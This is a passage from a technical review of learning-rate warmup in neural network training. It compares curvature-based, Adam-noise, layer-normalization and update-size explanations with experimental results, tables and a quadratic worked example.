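The later derivation gives a threshold of 38/η for Adam at β₁ = 0.9, within about 5% of the fitted value. A fitted threshold alone would normally be weak evidence, because a free constant can make almost any two curves cross at the right moment. The agreement makes the appendix one of the better pieces of evidence that preconditioned sharpness limits the learning rate in transformers. However, the evidence comes from a single set of small runs, and the measurement does not show whether the eigenvalue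 was high from the first step or rose to the threshold later.

Kalra and colleagues used AdamW to train a larger transformer, with 12 layers and 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of web text. At all three learning rates they tried, the preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup and then stayed at the threshold until the learning rate decayed.

They also trained the model at a constant learning rate with no warmup. The preconditioned sharpness rose until it reached the threshold, then oscillated around it. So the model was not too sharp for that learning rate at the start, at least when measurements began, and it trained without warmup. A higher learning rate would have had a lower threshold, so the result cannot be extended to every peak rate, but it is the closest thing to a direct counterexample among these studies.

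The rise in preconditioned sharpness at a constant learning rate also helps to interpret its fall during warmup. If the sharpness tends to rise when the learning rate doesn't limit it, then the falling threshold must have pushed it down. Kalra and Barkeshli described this as a "head-on collision" in networks that start flat. The sharpness could also drop before the collision as the divisors grow, but over too few steps to stand out in a run of thousands.

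### Deeper and larger models

All of these models are small or shallow by current standards. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained three larger models in the style of Llama 3, with 8, 16 and 32 layers, the same width, and 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used web text and AdamW, with a linear warmup of 2,000 steps to a peak learning rate of 0.008.

The 8-layer model trained smoothly, with low and steady curvature. In the 16-layer and 32-layer models, both the ordinary and the preconditioned sharpness spiked during warmup, and training diverged. The curvature values are normalized, so they show when the spikes occurred but are hard to compare with the threshold, which is 4,750 at the peak learning rate.

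Their theory gives a reason to expect more curvature in deeper models. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to its input, so a small change in the input can grow a little at every layer. If it grows by at most 10% per layer, it can be 2.1 times as large after 8 layers and 21 times as large after 32. The bound on the sharpness grows with the square of this factor, so it is about 100 times higher for the deeper model. Ramasinghe and colleagues point out that this is only an upper bound, and that shortcut connections and normalization can keep the real curvature far below it. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the theory.

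The peak rate in these runs, 0.008, was twenty times the 0.0004 that the team used for their own well-tuned baseline. At 0.0004, the threshold is 95,000. A 2,000-step warmup to that peak raises the learning rate by 2·10⁻⁷ per step. If the preconditioned sharpness started at 10⁶, as in one of the fully connected networks, and did not change, the learning rate would reach its limit of 3.8·10⁻⁵ at step 190. With the same number of warmup steps and a peak of 0.008, it would reach that limit by step 10, leaving far less time for the divisors to grow or for the loss to flatten.

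The experiment is good evidence that depth affects how high a learning rate a transformer can tolerate, but it does not show that a deep transformer at an ordinary rate is too sharp early in training. Walsh and colleagues found something similar, though they did not measure curvature. OLMo 2 trained normally at four times its usual peak learning rate but failed at ten times.

Ramasinghe and colleagues also saw Adam's divisors grow during curvature spikes, which partly offsets the rise in preconditioned sharpness. They give three reasons why this may not be enough:

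- The divisors react over about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 1,000 steps at β₂ = 0.999 and half of their warmup.
- Adam has one divisor per parameter, so it cannot single out a sharp direction that mixes many parameters.
- Momentum can carry the parameters too far even after the divisors have begun to grow.

Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at the released checkpoints of OLMo 2, which has 7 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these studies. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in training, rose through the rest of pretraining, and kept rising through the final stage, which used different data.

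The later rise is expected, because Adam's threshold also rose. OLMo 2's learning rate followed a cosine curve after the warmup and was down to about 19% of its peak when the main stage ended, which raised the threshold more than fivefold, from about 127,000 to 680,000. The early fall is harder to interpret. The warmup took 2,000 steps, or about 8 billion of the main stage's 4 trillion tokens, and Kalra and colleagues do not state in the text how early the first checkpoint is or how many checkpoints come from the warmup. If the critical sharpness was still falling after step 2,000, a rising learning rate cannot have been the cause, because the rate was then going down.

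The method also can't detect the high preconditioned sharpness that small divisors would cause in Adam's first steps, even with a checkpoint from step 1. This is because the team had to rebuild Adam's running means, and the rebuilt mean of squared gradients averages over 100 batches, while the real one at step 1 contains a single gradient.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Model | Optimizer | Quantity measured | Result early in training |
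|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Language models, 6 layers | SGD with Nesterov momentum | Sharpness | Some runs start below 2/η, sharpen within a few steps and diverge. |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Translation models, 6 layers | Probably SGD with momentum | Sharpness | Training diverges with 0, 400 and 4,000 steps of warmup. |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Transformers with three warmup lengths | Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | It follows the schedule, and training is unstable when it crosses about 40/η. |
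| Kalra and Barkeshli | 4 layers, width 128 | Plain mini-batch gradient descent | Sharpness, and the loss after a first step | The model starts flat and has no catapult at the start. |
| Zhou and colleagues | 93 and 170 million parameters, 8 layers | AdamW | Sharpness | It is very low at initialization, jumps at the first update, then falls steeply. |
| Kalra and colleagues | About 100 million parameters, 12 layers | AdamW | Preconditioned sharpness | It falls during warmup to the threshold. At a constant rate, it rises to the threshold. |
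| Kalra and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | AdamW | Critical sharpness | It falls fast, then rises for the rest of training. |
| Ramasinghe and colleagues | 640 million to 3 billion parameters, 8 to 32 layers | AdamW | Sharpness and preconditioned sharpness | Both spike during warmup in the 16-layer and 32-layer models, which diverge at a peak rate of 0.008. |

The largest disagreement is between the steep fall in sharpness that Zhou and colleagues found and the rise to the threshold that Kalra and colleagues found at a constant learning rate. Both groups trained models of similar size with AdamW on the same kind of web text, but Zhou and colleagues measured the ordinary Hessian and Kalra and colleagues measured the preconditioned one. Gradients tend to shrink after the first phase of training, which lowers the divisors in the preconditioner and can raise the preconditioned sharpness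 while the ordinary sharpness falls. Both results can therefore be right, but only the preconditioned sharpness can serve as evidence about Adam's stability, because only it has a known stability limit.

It is unclear whether the sharpness fell naturally in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. The learning rate was constant from step 16 onwards, so a rising rate did not drive most of the fall, which is consistent with natural sharpness reduction. But the loss also spiked and stalled in these short-warmup runs, so a catapult may have caused some or all of the fall. Because the runs were already unstable, we can't tell from them how the sharpness would have changed on its own.

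Kalra and colleagues saw preconditioned sharpness decline smoothly during warmup, while Ramasinghe and colleagues saw it spike. The second study's peak learning rate of 0.008 is a likely reason for the difference, because it made the threshold fall twenty times as fast as it would have under the team's tuned schedule. Adam's settings may also have contributed. The 100-million-parameter model used β₂ = 0.95, so its divisors adjusted within about 20 steps. If the larger models used the common default of 0.999, their divisors needed about 1,000 steps.

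Scale is hard to separate from depth and schedule. Zhou and colleagues' larger models, up to 530 million parameters, were wider but not deeper, and all their LLaMA-style models had 8 layers. The models with 93 million and 170 million parameters spiked at a peak learning rate of 0.0078 after a 16-step warmup. Ramasinghe and colleagues' 8-layer model reached almost the same peak after a 2,000-step warmup and stayed smooth. The two studies suggest that a shallow transformer can tolerate a very high rate after a long warmup, but that a long warmup is not enough for a deeper one at that rate. Width, data and Adam's settings also differed, so the comparison is rough.

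Gradient noise lowers the sharpness at which training settles. Batches of a million tokens or more brought the 100-million-parameter model close to the full-batch threshold. The OLMo 2 measurements used batches of 16 sequences, although the model had trained on batches of 1,024. This made the noise in each gradient about eight times as large. The noise changes Adam's divisors and the direction of the update, along which Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness, so the absolute values may be far from those of the original run. The trend is probably more reliable, because the batch size was the same at every checkpoint.

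### Separating cause from effect

None of these studies establishes that high curvature makes the early steps fail. A loss spike can also raise the sharpness, by moving the parameters into a region where the weights and gradients are larger. In the cubic model of self-stabilization, the sharpness peaks a few steps before the loss does, so measurements at every step could show which came first, and Ramasinghe and colleagues have a method fast enough to make them. But even if the sharpness rose first, some other change could have caused both the rise and the spike.

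A better test would change the movement along sharp directions and almost nothing else. One could save a run that is about to fail, such as the 16-layer model during its warmup to a learning rate of 0.008, just before its preconditioned sharpness crosses the threshold. Three copies would continue training on the same data. The first would train as before. The experimenter would remove each update's components along the few sharpest directions of the preconditioned Hessian in the second copy, and along the same number of random directions in the third.

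Most of the length of a billion-parameter update usually lies outside any ten directions, so all three copies would take steps of nearly the same size. If only the copy without sharp movement avoided failure, curvature would be the cause. If all three failed, the long steps would be causing harm in some other way, and lower sharpness would not have helped. The test would have to be short because, as Jastrzębski and others found in 2019, removing movement along the sharpest direction lets the sharpness rise further. New directions would soon cross the threshold and need removing too.

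A different experiment would settle whether the sharpness falls by itself. A warmup of 2,000 steps to 3·10⁻⁴ covers a training time (the sum of all the learning rates) of 0.3. A second run from the same starting weights could cover the same training time in 30,000 steps at a constant rate of 10⁻⁵, where Adam's threshold is 3.8 million. Adam's divisors depend on the number of steps as well as the distance travelled, so the comparison should also include the second run at step 2,000.

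If preconditioned sharpness fell as far in the slow run as in the run with warmup, the rising learning rate would not be what lowers it. Switching the slow run straight to the peak rate would then show whether training at the low rate first is enough, without a gradual increase. The constant-rate result from Kalra and colleagues suggests instead that the slow run's preconditioned sharpness would climb and the switch would set off a catapult.

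## Other explanations of why warmup helps

Practitioners adopted warmup several years before Gilmer and colleagues measured its effect on sharpness, and researchers have proposed other reasons why it works. Nearly all of them agree that the first steps at the full learning rate are too large, but they disagree about what makes those steps large and what harm they do.

### Warmup in image training and the first transformer

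The ResNet image networks' designers had already used a low constant learning rate early in training in their 2016 work. Warmup took its present form a year later, when Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour using batches of 8,192 images on 256 GPUs. They lost no accuracy compared with the usual batches of 256 images, which took 29 hours on 8 GPUs.

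Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass through the data, so each step has to go further. The linear scaling rule multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch grows k-fold. With a learning rate of η, k small-batch steps move the parameters by η times the sum of k gradients. One step on the same examples with a rate of kη makes the same move if the gradients do not change during the k small steps. Early in training, the network changes too fast for this condition to hold.

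Keeping the rate at η for five epochs (passes through the data) and then jumping to kη could make the training error spike. Raising the rate evenly from η to kη over five epochs, about 780 steps, solved the problem, and the exact length of this increase mattered little.

This reason also involves curvature, because a gradient can change between steps only if the loss curves. Along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, k small steps multiply the error by (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, while one step k times as large multiplies it by 1 − kηλ. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images gives k = 32. When kηλ is 0.1, both multipliers are about 0.90. When kηλ is 3, the small steps shrink the error to 4% of its size, while the large step flips its sign and doubles it.

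Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* that when the batch is made much larger, the curvature of the loss typically does not support a proportional increase in the learning rate.

The original transformer trained with Adam, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote its whole schedule as one formula:

η_t = min(t^(−1/2), t · T^(−3/2)) / √d

The schedule in "Attention Is All You Need" raises the learning rate in a straight line over T = 4,000 warmup steps. The rate peaks at 1/√(dT), or about 7·10⁻⁴, where d = 512 is the length of each token's vector, and then falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number. The paper gives no reason for the warmup. Because T also sets the peak, cutting the warmup from 4,000 steps to 1,000 doubles the peak rate, so a run that fails after such a cut may have failed because of the higher peak.

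### Too few gradients in Adam's averages

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, proposed an explanation specific to optimizers like Adam. When they trained a transformer to translate German into English, the training loss stayed around 10 without warmup and fell below 3 with it.

Adam multiplies each parameter's average gradient by 1/√v̂. At the first step v̂ contains a single squared gradient, so the multiplier is 1/|g|. If g comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, values very close to zero are common enough to make the variance of 1/|g| infinite. The variance falls as v̂ averages over more gradients, and is approximately

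ρ / (2(ρ − 2)(ρ − 4)σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient and ρ, which must be above 4, is the effective number of gradients in the average. The variance at ρ = 5 is more than 100 times the variance at ρ = 500. With β₂ = 0.999, ρ is about 98 at step 100 and 836 at step 1,000.

RAdam, the optimizer based on this analysis, multiplies each step by a factor that keeps the variance at its final level. While ρ is 4 or less, RAdam skips the division by √v̂.

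They tested the idea with two other variants of Adam, both without warmup. Adam-2k spent 2,000 extra steps updating only v, with the parameters frozen, and then trained normally. Adam-eps raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which keeps the divisors away from zero. Both avoided the failure, although Adam-eps did much worse than Adam-2k or ordinary warmup.

These tests show that the values of Adam's divisors matter, but they don't show that noise makes them harmful. Both variants also remove the smallest divisors, which would lower the high initial preconditioned sharpness that Kalra and Barkeshli found even in full-batch runs.

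Ma and Yarats (2019), in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization*, argued that a noisy multiplier need not produce noisy steps. Adam's step is proportional to m̂/√v̂, and when v̂ is small by chance, m̂ is usually small too. On the first step, for example, every parameter moves by the same distance η, even though the variance of the multiplier is infinite. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they found that |m| and √v were extremely correlated early in training. The gradients were also not centred on zero. For most parameters, the gradient's mean was larger than its standard deviation at the start, and noise consistently dominated only after about step 50.

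They also pointed out that RAdam's factor depends only on β₂ and the step number, never on the gradients. RAdam is therefore four steps of momentum followed by Adam with a fixed warmup. For β₂ = 0.999, the factor compares with a linear warmup as follows:

| Step | RAdam's factor | Linear warmup over 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.83 | 1 |

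A linear warmup over 2/(1 − β₂) steps, or 2,000 steps for β₂ = 0.999, performed almost identically to RAdam on image classification, language modelling and translation. For example, a transformer language model trained at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁴ reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 19.5 with either method. RAdam was worse in a few settings with β₂ = 0.99. At the same learning rate, for instance, its perplexity was 22.4, compared with 20.8 for linear warmup. Every run in this comparison used some form of warmup, so the results show that RAdam works as a warmup schedule but don't explain why warmup helps.

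The strongest evidence against the noise explanation is that warmup also helps optimizers that have no v̂. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a translation transformer trained with plain SGD and no warmup was still just above zero after 15 epochs on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) found that warmup improved GPT-2 training with a version of Lion. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues, 2026) used warmup with Lion, Muon and normalized SGD, all of which fix the size of each update. Noisy divisors may worsen the problem under Adam, but they can't be the general cause.

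*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives a simpler version of the explanation, attributing the need for warmup to v starting at zero. Adam's bias correction already deals with this. Without the correction, the first step would be about 3.2 times as long.

### The position of layer normalization

Xiong and colleagues trace the need for warmup to the architecture. Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. In the original, post-norm transformer, it comes after each sub-layer F has added its output to the main path:

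x ← LayerNorm(x + F(x))

In the pre-norm version, it acts only on the input to the sub-layer, and the model has one extra normalization before the final prediction:

x ← x + F(LayerNorm(x))

During backpropagation, layer normalization multiplies the gradient by roughly √d/|x|, where |x| is the length of the vector before normalization. In a post-norm model at initialization, the squared length is about 1.5d at every depth. In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the main path, so its squared length grows with every layer and is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d after l layers, or between 7d and 19d after 12 layers. The final normalization therefore shrinks the gradient about two to three and a half times more than in a post-norm model.

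"On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture" proves that the gradient of the last feed-forward layer is at most of order d√(ln d) in a post-norm model and d√(ln d / L) in a pre-norm model with L layers. Upper bounds alone can't show that the post-norm gradient is larger, but the paper's measurements are consistent with that. As depth increased from 6 to 14 layers, the size of the gradient stayed around 1.6 in post-norm models and fell in pre-norm models. In post-norm models, the gradients were also much larger near the output than near the input.

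The main test used German-to-English translation. A post-norm model trained with Adam scored about 34 BLEU with a 4,000-step warmup and 8.45 with none. A 500-step warmup gave 31.16 at a peak rate of 5·10⁻⁴ but 2.77 at 10⁻³. A pre-norm model reached about 34 without warmup, and after nine epochs it was nearly as good as the post-norm model was after fifteen.

They repeated the comparison with BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. The pre-norm version started at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁴ without warmup. The post-norm version diverged at rates that high, so they trained it at 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 warmup steps. They report that the pre-norm model trained about 40% faster, but the threefold difference in learning rate may account for some of the speedup.

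Kosson and colleagues point out that large gradients explain large first steps under SGD but not under Adam. A large gradient can still be a warning sign, because it means the loss is sensitive to the weights. The main part of the Hessian grows with the square of the gradients of the network's outputs. If those gradients double, this part quadruples while Adam's divisors only double, so the preconditioned curvature doubles. On this reading, the position of layer normalization matters because it changes the curvature at initialization.

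Developers of pre-norm models still use warmup, even though these models can train without it. One reason is that Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether warmup improves pre-norm models. They compared pre-norm models without warmup only to post-norm models with it, so their results show that a pre-norm model can do without warmup on these tasks.

Later results with other models suggest that warmup would have helped. Kosson and colleagues could not train GPT-2, a pre-norm model, as well without warmup. Some of the pre-norm language models that Gilmer and colleagues trained with momentum diverged. The theory also describes only the starting weights, but Zhou and colleagues found that the sharpness jumps after the first update.

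Another reason to include warmup is that it takes far less compute than repeating a large run that failed. It took up about 0.2% of OLMo 2's main training stage.

### How far each update moves the weights

As an alternative to the noise explanation, Ma and Yarats proposed that warmup helps because Adam's first steps are longer than its later ones. They simulated 25,000 parameters at a minimum of the loss, where the gradients are pure noise. The median step size started at the learning rate η and fell to about 0.16η within 40 steps, because momentum averages gradients of opposite signs, which largely cancel. For independent gradients, the mean square of this average is (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of a single gradient's, or 1/19 when β₁ = 0.9. Its root-mean-square size is therefore about 0.23 of a single gradient's, and its median size is about 0.15 on the same scale, which matches the simulation.

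Forty steps is far shorter than most warmups. Ma and Yarats acknowledged this and left open why Adam needs so long a warmup.

Kosson and colleagues studied this question by testing three measures of update size. They mainly used a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on web text for 5,000 steps with 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch. Their learning-rate schedules differed only in the warmup, with the same peak and the same decline over the second half of training. With AdamW, runs without warmup learned faster at first, but then fell behind runs with a 250-step warmup (5% of training) and never caught up.

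The simplest measure is the length of the update. Adam's bias correction assumes that successive gradients agree. When they are independent, it lengthens the update by a factor of

√((1 + β₁ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ))

With β₁ = 0.9, this is 4.4 at step 1, 1.4 at step 10 and 1.1 at step 22. To remove the effect, they built LionA, a version of Lion whose updates always have the same length at a given learning rate, but warmup still helped.

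They next measured the angle by which an update turns each neuron's weight vector. Normalization layers can make a network's output depend on the direction of the weights but not their length. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, an update that moves each one by 3·10⁻⁴ turns the vector by about 0.9 degrees. If the standard deviation later grows to 0.1, the same update turns it by less than 0.2 degrees. Early updates can therefore change the direction of the weights quickly, even if every update has the same length. LionAR, a second version of Lion, makes each update proportional to the size of the weights and keeps the size of the weights fixed. This reduced the benefit of warmup further but did not eliminate it.

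The last measure, the relative change in a neuron's output, depends on whether the gradients of different examples agree. If they point in unrelated directions, the output for each example changes mostly because of that example's own gradient, whereas gradients that agree all change every output in the same direction. For a neuron with many inputs, an update of a given length changes the outputs up to √B times as much when all B gradients in the batch agree as when they are pure noise, which is up to 22 times as much for a batch of 480.

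Kosson and colleagues found that the gradients of different examples agreed strongly at the start of GPT-2 training and less as it went on. They measured this with the critical batch size, above which larger batches no longer justify proportionally larger steps. It is roughly the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient, so strong agreement makes it small. The critical batch size was below 480 for almost the whole run and lowest at the start, when a learning rate suited to the full batch would be much too high.

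These are their results for GPT-2 without warmup:

| Optimizer | What it controls | Result without warmup |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Nothing beyond Adam's usual scaling | Clearly worse than with warmup |
| RAdam with weight decay | Early step sizes, through a built-in warmup | Better than AdamW, but worse than long warmups |
| LionA | Length of each update | Still significantly worse than with warmup |
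| LionAR | Angle by which weight vectors turn | Still worse, but by less |
| LionAR, smaller steps when gradients agree | Estimated change in outputs | Warmup no longer helped, but results were slightly worse overall |
| LionAR, momentum of 0.98 | Angle, with each gradient spread over more steps | Best without warmup |

RAdam fell short here because its β₂ was 0.95. At that value, its built-in warmup lasts only about 2/(1 − β₂) = 40 steps, and even a linear warmup of 100 steps was too short for the best result. The version with higher momentum also used Nesterov momentum and smaller initial steps, but these helped less than the higher momentum. LionA still needed warmup with the same changes, which suggests that controlling the angle was essential.

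The pattern was similar on a second dataset. In Llama-style models with 124 million and 209 million parameters, LionAR alone removed the need for warmup. Kosson and colleagues suggest that the critical batch size may have been larger in these models, but they do not know why.

They also looked for the lasting damage that large early updates cause. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they multiplied the learning rate by 8 or 128 for the first five epochs. These are the final test accuracies:

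| Network | Normal rate | 8 times the rate | 128 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Leaky ReLU units | 92.2% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| Standard, with biases frozen at the start | 92.3% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

The damage matched the number of dead ReLU units, which output zero for every input and so stop learning. Leaky ReLU units still respond to negative inputs and can recover. Training the standard network four times as long did not repair it. Kalra and Barkeshli similarly found layers of zeros in image networks that had failed under Adam. This explanation applies less directly to GPT-2, whose smooth units do not output exactly zero for negative inputs.

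Despite these results, Kosson and colleagues recommend a short warmup, because the methods that remove it need substantial changes to the optimizer and more testing.

### Changes in the last layers

To find out which layers warmup protects, Gotmare and colleagues trained the convolutional network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 5,000 images and a learning rate of 2.5. They measured how much each layer changed over the first 200 steps by comparing its activations before and after. The fully connected layers at the end of the network changed much more without warmup than with it. When they froze those layers for the first 200 steps and trained the rest at the full rate, the network did about as well as with warmup. They found similar results with two ResNets.

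The experiment shows where the instability starts but not what causes it. It is also compatible with the curvature account, because freezing some parameters amounts to deleting their rows and columns from the Hessian, which can never increase its largest eigenvalue.

### Which predictions differ

Some of these explanations describe the same thing as the curvature account in other quantities, most clearly the one based on the angle of an update. Kosson and colleagues argue that curvature is a somewhat arbitrary measure when the output doesn't depend on the length of the weights, because doubling the weights divides the curvature by four without changing the network's output. But doubling the weights also reduces the angle of each update. Under SGD, the sharpness and the angle are both divided by four. Under Adam, the gradients and the divisors halve, so the preconditioned sharpness and the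 angle both halve. A weight vector that turns too fast and a loss that is too sharp for the learning rate can therefore be the same problem.

Agreement between gradients is also related to sharpness. Suppose each of N examples has an output gradient of length s and a loss with curvature a with respect to the output. The largest eigenvalue of the main part of the Hessian is then as² if all the output gradients point the same way, and as²/N if they are all perpendicular. Strong agreement early in training would therefore tend to raise the sharpness, though s and a also change.

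The noise explanation and the idea that large updates damage the network's nonlinear units are real competitors, because either could be true at low sharpness. Several changes to training separate the explanations:

| Change to training | Expected if sharpness is the cause | Expected under the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch Adam, with no sampling noise | Early instability remains | Noise: the instability goes away | It remained in small networks. |
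| An optimizer without v̂ | Warmup can still help | Noise: no need for warmup | Warmup still helped with SGD and Lion. |
| Pre-norm instead of post-norm | Warmup can still help if sharpness rises after the start | Large gradients near the output: no need for warmup | No need in translation and BERT, but GPT-2 still benefited. |
| Updates of constant length | Warmup can still help | Update length: no need for warmup | GPT-2 still benefited. |
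| Leaky ReLU units | No clear reason for less damage | Dead units: less lasting damage | Damage was smaller in a small ResNet. |

The most informative test would limit the size of the updates while leaving the sharpness unchanged. LionAR, which rotates the weights at the full rate from the first step, comes closest. The two Llama-style models did as well this way as with warmup. If their loss had been far too sharp for updates of that size, the runs should have become unstable.

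However, LionAR also rescales the weights' updates, which changes the kind of sharpness that matters, and Kosson and colleagues did not measure sharpness in their runs. A line search during the first steps could show whether LionAR starts above the critical learning rate. If it does and still trains well, high early sharpness would not be a sufficient reason for warmup. If it starts below, LionAR may work because it removes the mismatch between the learning rate and the curvature.

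The success of higher momentum doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. Kosson and colleagues attribute it to smaller updates that later gradients can partly cancel. But raising β₁ from 0.9 to 0.98 also raises Adam's stability threshold from 38/η to 198/η, so training could remain stable at about five times the preconditioned sharpness with the same learning rate. Lion has a different update rule, so this calculation only suggests what might have happened in their runs.

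More recent work extends the curvature account to optimizers with fixed-size updates. Riabinin and colleagues trained language models with Lion, Muon and normalized SGD and measured how much the gradient changed per unit of distance moved. This ratio fell as the loss fell, roughly with the square of the gap between the loss and its estimated minimum. Curvature was therefore higher early in training, which gives a reason for warmup even with these optimizers. The ratio measures curvature along the path, not the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so it doesn't show whether these runs were near a stability threshold.

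## How long warmup should last and what can replace it

Most developers set the length of warmup by habit, either as a fixed number of steps or as a fixed share of the run. A 2,000-step warmup and a 2% warmup are the same length in a run of 100,000 steps, but in a run of a million steps the 2% warmup lasts 20,000 steps. If warmup only has to get training past a dangerous early phase, a fixed number of steps should be enough, because that phase should last about as long in a short run as in a long one.

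Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, tested this by varying the peak learning rate, warmup length and training length together. They trained Llama-style models with about 60, 100 and 350 million parameters on web text, using AdamW and batches of 131,072 tokens. The learning rate stayed at its peak after warmup, so each run gave a result for every training length up to 128,000 steps. They tested 33 combinations of model size and peak rate, with peaks from 10⁻⁴ to 8·10⁻³ and warmups from zero to 50,000 steps (64,000 for the largest model).

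### The shortest safe warmup and the best one

Runs failed at high peak learning rates when the warmup was too short. Preventing failure took a longer warmup at higher peak rates, with smaller batches and in larger models. The curvature account predicts all these effects. A higher rate lowers the stability threshold, the noisier gradients from smaller batches lower the sharpness at which training settles, and the largest model had 24 layers, compared with 8 in the smallest.

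That shortest warmup was often far shorter than the one that gave the lowest loss. These are the best runs at 128,000 steps for each model size, with the peak rate and the warmup tuned together:

| Model | Peak rate | Warmup steps | Share of the run | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 0.004 | 30,000 | 23% | 3.404 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 50,000 | 39% | 3.246 |
| 350 million | 0.004 | 40,000 | 31% | 2.983 |

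For the 100-million-parameter model, 50,000 steps was the longest warmup on the grid, so the true optimum may be longer still.

These warmups take up roughly a hundred times the usual share of training, but the peak rates are also more than ten times the 3·10⁻⁴ of OLMo 2. At lower peaks the best warmup is short. For the smallest model, the best tested warmup (in steps) changed with the length of training as follows:

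| Peak rate | 8,000 steps | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 384 | 768 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 128 | 768 | 768 | 1,500 |
| 0.005 | 768 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

At a peak learning rate of 0.0005, the best warmup for the longest run is 0.6% of training, close to common practice. At 0.005, the best warmup is 39 times as long for a run 16 times as long. Neither a fixed number of steps nor a fixed share of training fits both rows. A sweep with Muon on the 100-million-parameter model gave the same pattern, with the best warmup for a 128,000-step run being 2,000 steps at the lowest peak rate and 50,000 at the highest.

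Avoiding training failure can't explain why the best warmup length keeps increasing. In one comparison at a high peak learning rate, training succeeded with both a shorter and a longer warmup. Loss was higher with the longer warmup at first, but it became lower than with the shorter one after both warmups had ended.

Warmup length also affects which peak learning rate looks best. When Topollai and Choromanska used at most 1,000 warmup steps, the high peak rates lost their advantage or failed. Tuning the learning rate with a short, fixed warmup can therefore lead to a rate that is too low.

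### Warmup on a loss whose curvature never changes

Topollai and Choromanska explain the benefit of long warmups with a quadratic loss, on which sharpness cannot fall. For example, the valley with curvatures 20 and 1 has a stability limit at a learning rate of 0.1, so a peak rate of 0.098 is just below it.

Along a direction with curvature λ, one step at rate η multiplies the loss by (1 − ηλ)². Writing this factor as e^−ρ gives

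ρ = −2 ln|1 − ηλ|

During a linear warmup the rate passes through every value between zero and η. The average of ρ over those values is

g = 2 + 2 · ((1 − ηλ) / ηλ) · ln|1 − ηλ|

For the valley, these formulas give:

| Direction | Loss after one step at the peak rate | Loss after one average warmup step |
|---|---|---|
| Across the valley (curvature 20) | × 0.92, or e^−0.08 | × 0.13, or e^−2.04 |
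| Along the valley (curvature 1) | × 0.81, or e^−0.21 | × 0.90, or e^−0.10 |

At the peak rate, each step across the valley overshoots and lands almost as high on the opposite wall, so the error hardly shrinks. During warmup the rate passes through 0.05, where a single step lands on the valley floor, and steps at nearby rates also remove most of the error. Along the valley, warmup only slows progress, because its steps are on average half as long as those at the peak rate.

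Suppose training starts at (0.001, 1), almost on the valley floor. A 10-step warmup changes the loss like this:

| Step | Loss without warmup | Loss with a 10-step warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0081 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 1.7·10⁻⁵ | 4.3·10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 3.4·10⁻⁹ | 1.4·10⁻⁹ |
| 200 | 8·10⁻¹³ | 2·10⁻¹⁸ |

The run with warmup has a higher loss at first because it has moved less far along the valley. Without warmup, the small error across the valley shrinks so slowly that it makes up most of the loss by step 100. The run with warmup removes that error in its first ten steps.

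The sharpness is 20 throughout both runs, so warmup can help, even long after it ends, on a loss that never gets flatter. An improvement in the final loss is therefore not enough to show that warmup lowered the sharpness, which has to be measured directly.

The same formulas show why a higher peak needs a longer warmup. In a long run, the best share of training to spend on warmup approaches

(ρ₁ − ρ₂₀) / ((ρ₁ − g₁) + (g₂₀ − ρ₂₀))

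where the subscripts are the curvatures. Above the stability limit, warmup also has to last for at least a share −ρ₂₀/(g₂₀ − ρ₂₀) of the run, or the error across the valley ends up larger than it began. Here are the values for four peak rates:

| Peak rate | Shortest warmup that prevents growth | Best warmup | Average shrinkage of the loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | none | none | e^−0.200 |
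| 0.098 | none | 6% of the run | e^−0.200 |
| 0.11 | 17% | 26% | e^−0.202 |
| 0.15 | 56% | 65% | e^−0.216 |

Warmup starts to help when the peak learning rate reaches 2/21, or about 0.095, which is the fixed rate that converges fastest in this valley. As with the language models, the table shows that higher peaks need more warmup to avoid failure and that the best warmup is longer than the shortest safe one.

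The last column shows that the quadratic with two curvatures gives little reason to choose a high peak rate, although it does account for how long warmup should last at a given peak. A warmup to 0.098 only matches the speed of a constant rate of 0.095 without warmup. A peak of 0.15, which is 50% above the stability limit, improves the shrinkage by just 8%, and the run would eventually diverge if it stayed at that rate.

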